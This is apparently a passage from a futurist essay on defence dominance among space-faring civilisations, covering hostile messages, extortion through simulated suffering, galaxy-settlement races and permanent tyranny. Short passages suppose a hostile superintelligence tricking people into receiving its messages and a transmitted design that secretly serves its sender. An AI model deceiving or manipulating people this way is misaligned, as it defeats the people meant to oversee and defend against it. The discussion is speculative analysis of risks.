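### Dangerous ideas and software

Sandberg expects computer viruses and clever ideas to be dangerous even where bombs and lasers are not. Sending a message takes very little energy, and distance does not weaken an argument or a program that arrives intact. If a sender used a message to win over the people or machines defending a power, it would have conquered that power without having to break through its defences.

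Rendall grants that hostile AI and harmful ideologies could spread at the speed of light between worlds that nobody could invade. But he expects some settlements to stop listening to messages from other worlds. He admits that some people would evade these controls, just as some people in the totalitarian states of the twentieth century still listened to foreign radio. A hostile superintelligence might also be very good at tricking people into tuning in. Some worlds would have their own superintelligence to help keep it out, and others might give up modern technology altogether.

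Rendall asks whether civilisation as a whole would survive, and for that it is enough for a few settlements to keep hostile messages out. If 1,000 settlements each have an independent 1 per cent chance of keeping a hostile message out, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.996 per cent. But each settlement still has a 99 per cent chance of failing, so it could not safely ignore what its neighbours were sending.

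A power that has to watch for projectiles also cannot easily ignore its neighbours' signals, because its telescopes must keep collecting light from them and its computers must analyse it. It could use very simple computers that cannot run a program hidden in the signal, but it would then have to give up news, science and trade from outside. Even Japan's shoguns, who shut out most foreigners, made the Dutch report on foreign events.

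Distance gives some protection against a message designed for a particular audience. A sender in Andromeda would know our computers and beliefs only as they were 2.5 million years earlier, and its message would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. This delay, which also spoils a laser's aim, would make it hard to exploit a particular flaw. It would matter less for a message with general appeal, such as the design of a useful machine that turned out to serve the sender.

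### Harm inside another power's borders

A power can also care about what its neighbours do to their own inhabitants. Britain had little to fear from Brazil in 1850, but that year the Royal Navy entered Brazilian ports to seize slave ships, and Brazil soon outlawed the slave trade. Britain also had commercial and political motives, but the campaign against the trade was largely moral.

If Brazil's ports had been impregnable, Britain could still have offered to pay Brazil to end its slave trade. Spain accepted £400,000 from Britain in 1817 in return for such a promise, but Spanish colonists in Cuba went on importing slaves for about another fifty years. If inspectors cannot enter a country, the government paying it cannot enforce the agreement or be sure that it is being kept.

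Such bargains can still benefit both sides. If ending a cruel practice would cost one power 5 units of wealth, and its neighbour would pay up to 30 to end it, any price in between leaves both better off. Forethought counts the loss of these gains from trade among moral worldviews as one of the drawbacks of dictatorship, and gives its argument in the essay *Convergence and Compromise*.

But a willingness to pay also invites extortion. A power with no interest in cruelty could threaten to start a cruel practice unless its neighbour paid it not to. In the mathematician John Nash's 1953 theory of bargaining with threats, each side announces what it will do if they fail to agree, and the two then divide what they gain by agreeing.

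Compassion makes a power easier to blackmail. Suppose a power could create millions of suffering minds in its own computers using 2 units of resources, and its neighbour would give up 30 units to prevent this. If the neighbour believes the threat, a deal saves the two powers 32 units between them. Nash's bargaining solution splits the saving equally, so the neighbour hands over 14 units, and each power ends up 16 units better off than if the threat had been carried out. If the neighbour would give up only 2 units to prevent the suffering, it would hand over nothing.

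A strong defence protects a power from conquest and destruction, but not from coercion by another power that threatens to make minds suffer inside its own territory. The threatening power can do this without sending anything across its victim's border. Its own strong defence also makes the threat safer to carry out, because nobody can rescue the suffering minds.

The standard reply is to refuse all such demands. If the blackmailer knows that its neighbour will never give in, carrying out the threat only leaves it 2 worse off. But the neighbour must keep refusing while it watches the suffering, and the blackmailer may doubt that it can. The neighbour may also refuse offers it should accept, because it may not be able to tell a power that has always practised some cruelty from one that adopted it for profit.

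A power could instead make itself impossible to contact. A blackmailer would have no reason to threaten a neighbour that it knew could not hear the threat. Cutting off contact would also prevent honest bargains, though, and it would not help the victims of a power that is cruel for reasons other than extortion.

Some people suggest that two civilisations that can never exchange a signal might still influence each other, if each can predict what the other would do and acts on that prediction. One could then threaten the other without sending anything. But this requires very detailed knowledge of a civilisation it can't observe, and a power that doesn't act on imagined threats gives others no reason to make them.

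Treaties might also ban extortion. Forethought thinks that advanced AI could enforce some treaties permanently. Each party would give its police and military machines the goal of upholding the treaty and check that the other's machines had the same goal. If this worked, neither government could later withdraw. But each would first have to let the other inspect the machines that protect it, which would take more openness than most allies have ever shown each other.

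### Who arrives first

MacAskill argues in his Forethought essay that if star systems are easy to defend, whoever receives them at the start could keep them indefinitely. The most valuable time to compete would then be before anyone owns them. A rule of finders keepers would give almost everything to the groups that are most powerful when settlement begins, while an auction would give it to the richest. A committee could try to divide the stars fairly, but its mistakes could also be permanent. Owners might later sell or give away some of their stars, but the final division would still depend heavily on the first one.

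MacAskill thinks this moment could come surprisingly soon after AI starts speeding up technological progress. He estimates that the Sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft at close to light speed to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

A slight difference in speed could decide who gets most of the territory. Suppose one power launches its ships at 99 per cent of the speed of light, and a rival launches ten years later at 99.9 per cent. The rival's ships take the lead about 1,100 light years from home and arrive first at everything beyond, which in the Milky Way is most of the stars. The faster ships need about three and a half times as much energy per kilogram. Each side therefore has a reason to hurry and to put more energy into speed, although both would be better off if they agreed on how to divide the territory and used less energy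 to reach it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that rivals who want to use the stars could probably agree to slow their race for galaxies so that less is wasted. He worries more about rivals who want only to grow, whom he calls locusts. On reaching a galaxy, locusts would burn it as fast as they could if this got them to the next one slightly sooner. A power that wanted to live in the galaxy would not do that, and so might fall behind. It also could not negotiate a slower race with the locusts, because they do not regard the burning as a waste.

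This is an objection to what Carlsmith and others call the strategy-stealing assumption, the idea that people with good values can copy whatever works for ruthless competitors and differ only in what they do with the resources they win. Carlsmith suspects that the assumption fails in other cases too. A power may be at a disadvantage if it refuses to lie, protects fragile biological humans, or takes time to think about what is right.

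One reader of Carlsmith's talk replies that there is about an 80 per cent chance that defence has the advantage in space. In that case, whoever reached a galaxy first could defend it with a small part of its resources. The reader concludes that leaving locusts completely unchecked would lose perhaps 20 per cent of the future's value.

That estimate covers the danger that locusts take galaxies from other people, but it seems to leave out the danger that locusts reach galaxies first. Strong defence would then protect the locusts' galaxies from everyone else.

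A better answer to Carlsmith is that the speed of light limits the head start the locusts can gain. If a ship travelled at 99.99 per cent of the speed of light to a galaxy a billion light years away, a rival could beat it by only about 100,000 years, however much fuel it burned. If MacAskill is right about the energy needed, a ship could travel that fast without anyone burning a galaxy. But 100,000 years is long enough to fortify a galaxy, so the locusts could still win much of the race if they were willing to burn the fuel needed for the last fraction of speed.

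The same reader thinks there is about a 40 per cent chance that someone could cause something like vacuum decay. Another commenter objected that defence cannot have the advantage in a universe where one power can destroy everything. The reader replied that by defence dominance he meant only that owners could keep resources from others who wanted them, and vacuum decay gives nobody any resources. His definition therefore does not cover destruction. If the two possibilities are independent, his estimates imply a 48 per cent chance that defence has the advantage and nobody can cause such a disaster.

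### Freedom for societies and for tyrants

Sandberg would welcome a future with many independent societies. He told 80,000 Hours that systems that force everyone to do the same thing are "terrifyingly dangerous", although one that only prevented humanity from destroying itself might be worth having. He fears that if a single authority ruled everywhere and its values were even slightly wrong, most of the future's value could be lost. Millidge's prediction of a stable patchwork of civilisations is attractive for the same reason, because other societies would not have to share one society's mistake.

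Others fear what rulers inside the patchwork would do to their own people. Vietnam's army drove the Khmer Rouge out of Cambodia's capital in January 1979, after the regime had caused the deaths of more than a million people. Tanzania's army overthrew Idi Amin in Uganda a few months later. Both regimes had attacked their neighbours first, so neither invasion was purely a rescue. But if Cambodia and Uganda had been impossible to invade, both regimes would probably have lasted longer.

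In the past, dictators eventually died, even if nobody could invade their countries. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind into a computer in the 1950s and giving every post in the government, police and army to a copy of himself. Such a regime could last indefinitely if outsiders didn't interfere, and strong defence would prevent them from interfering. MacAskill also expects people who seize absolute power to be unusually likely to be cruel. He leaves open whether permanent defence dominance would be good or bad overall.

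Suppose every government has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. If one government ruled everyone, there would be a 10 per cent chance that everyone lived under tyranny and a 90 per cent chance that nobody did. If there were 1,000 independent governments with equal populations, about 100 would almost certainly become tyrannies. On average, a tenth of all people would live under tyranny in either case.

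Someone whose greatest fear is losing everything should prefer the 1,000 governments, but someone who thinks no amount of happiness elsewhere can make up for permanent torture should prefer the single world government, because it has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding torture altogether. This assumes that a world government is no more likely to go wrong than a small one. Forethought argues that a government without competitors faces less pressure to change, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

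Carlsmith sees a similar choice in how to deal with locusts. He thinks the best futures probably require preventing some kinds of competition, but anyone with enough power to do that could also become a tyrant.

Subjects might be able to use strong defence against their own rulers, as French barons did when they held castles against their kings. If a few thousand people could afford a habitat that no army could take, a tyrant would struggle to keep anyone who wanted to leave. But MacAskill points out that future rulers may be able to choose the values of the people they create. Subjects designed to be loyal would not want to leave, and outsiders who thought this terrible could not stop it by force.
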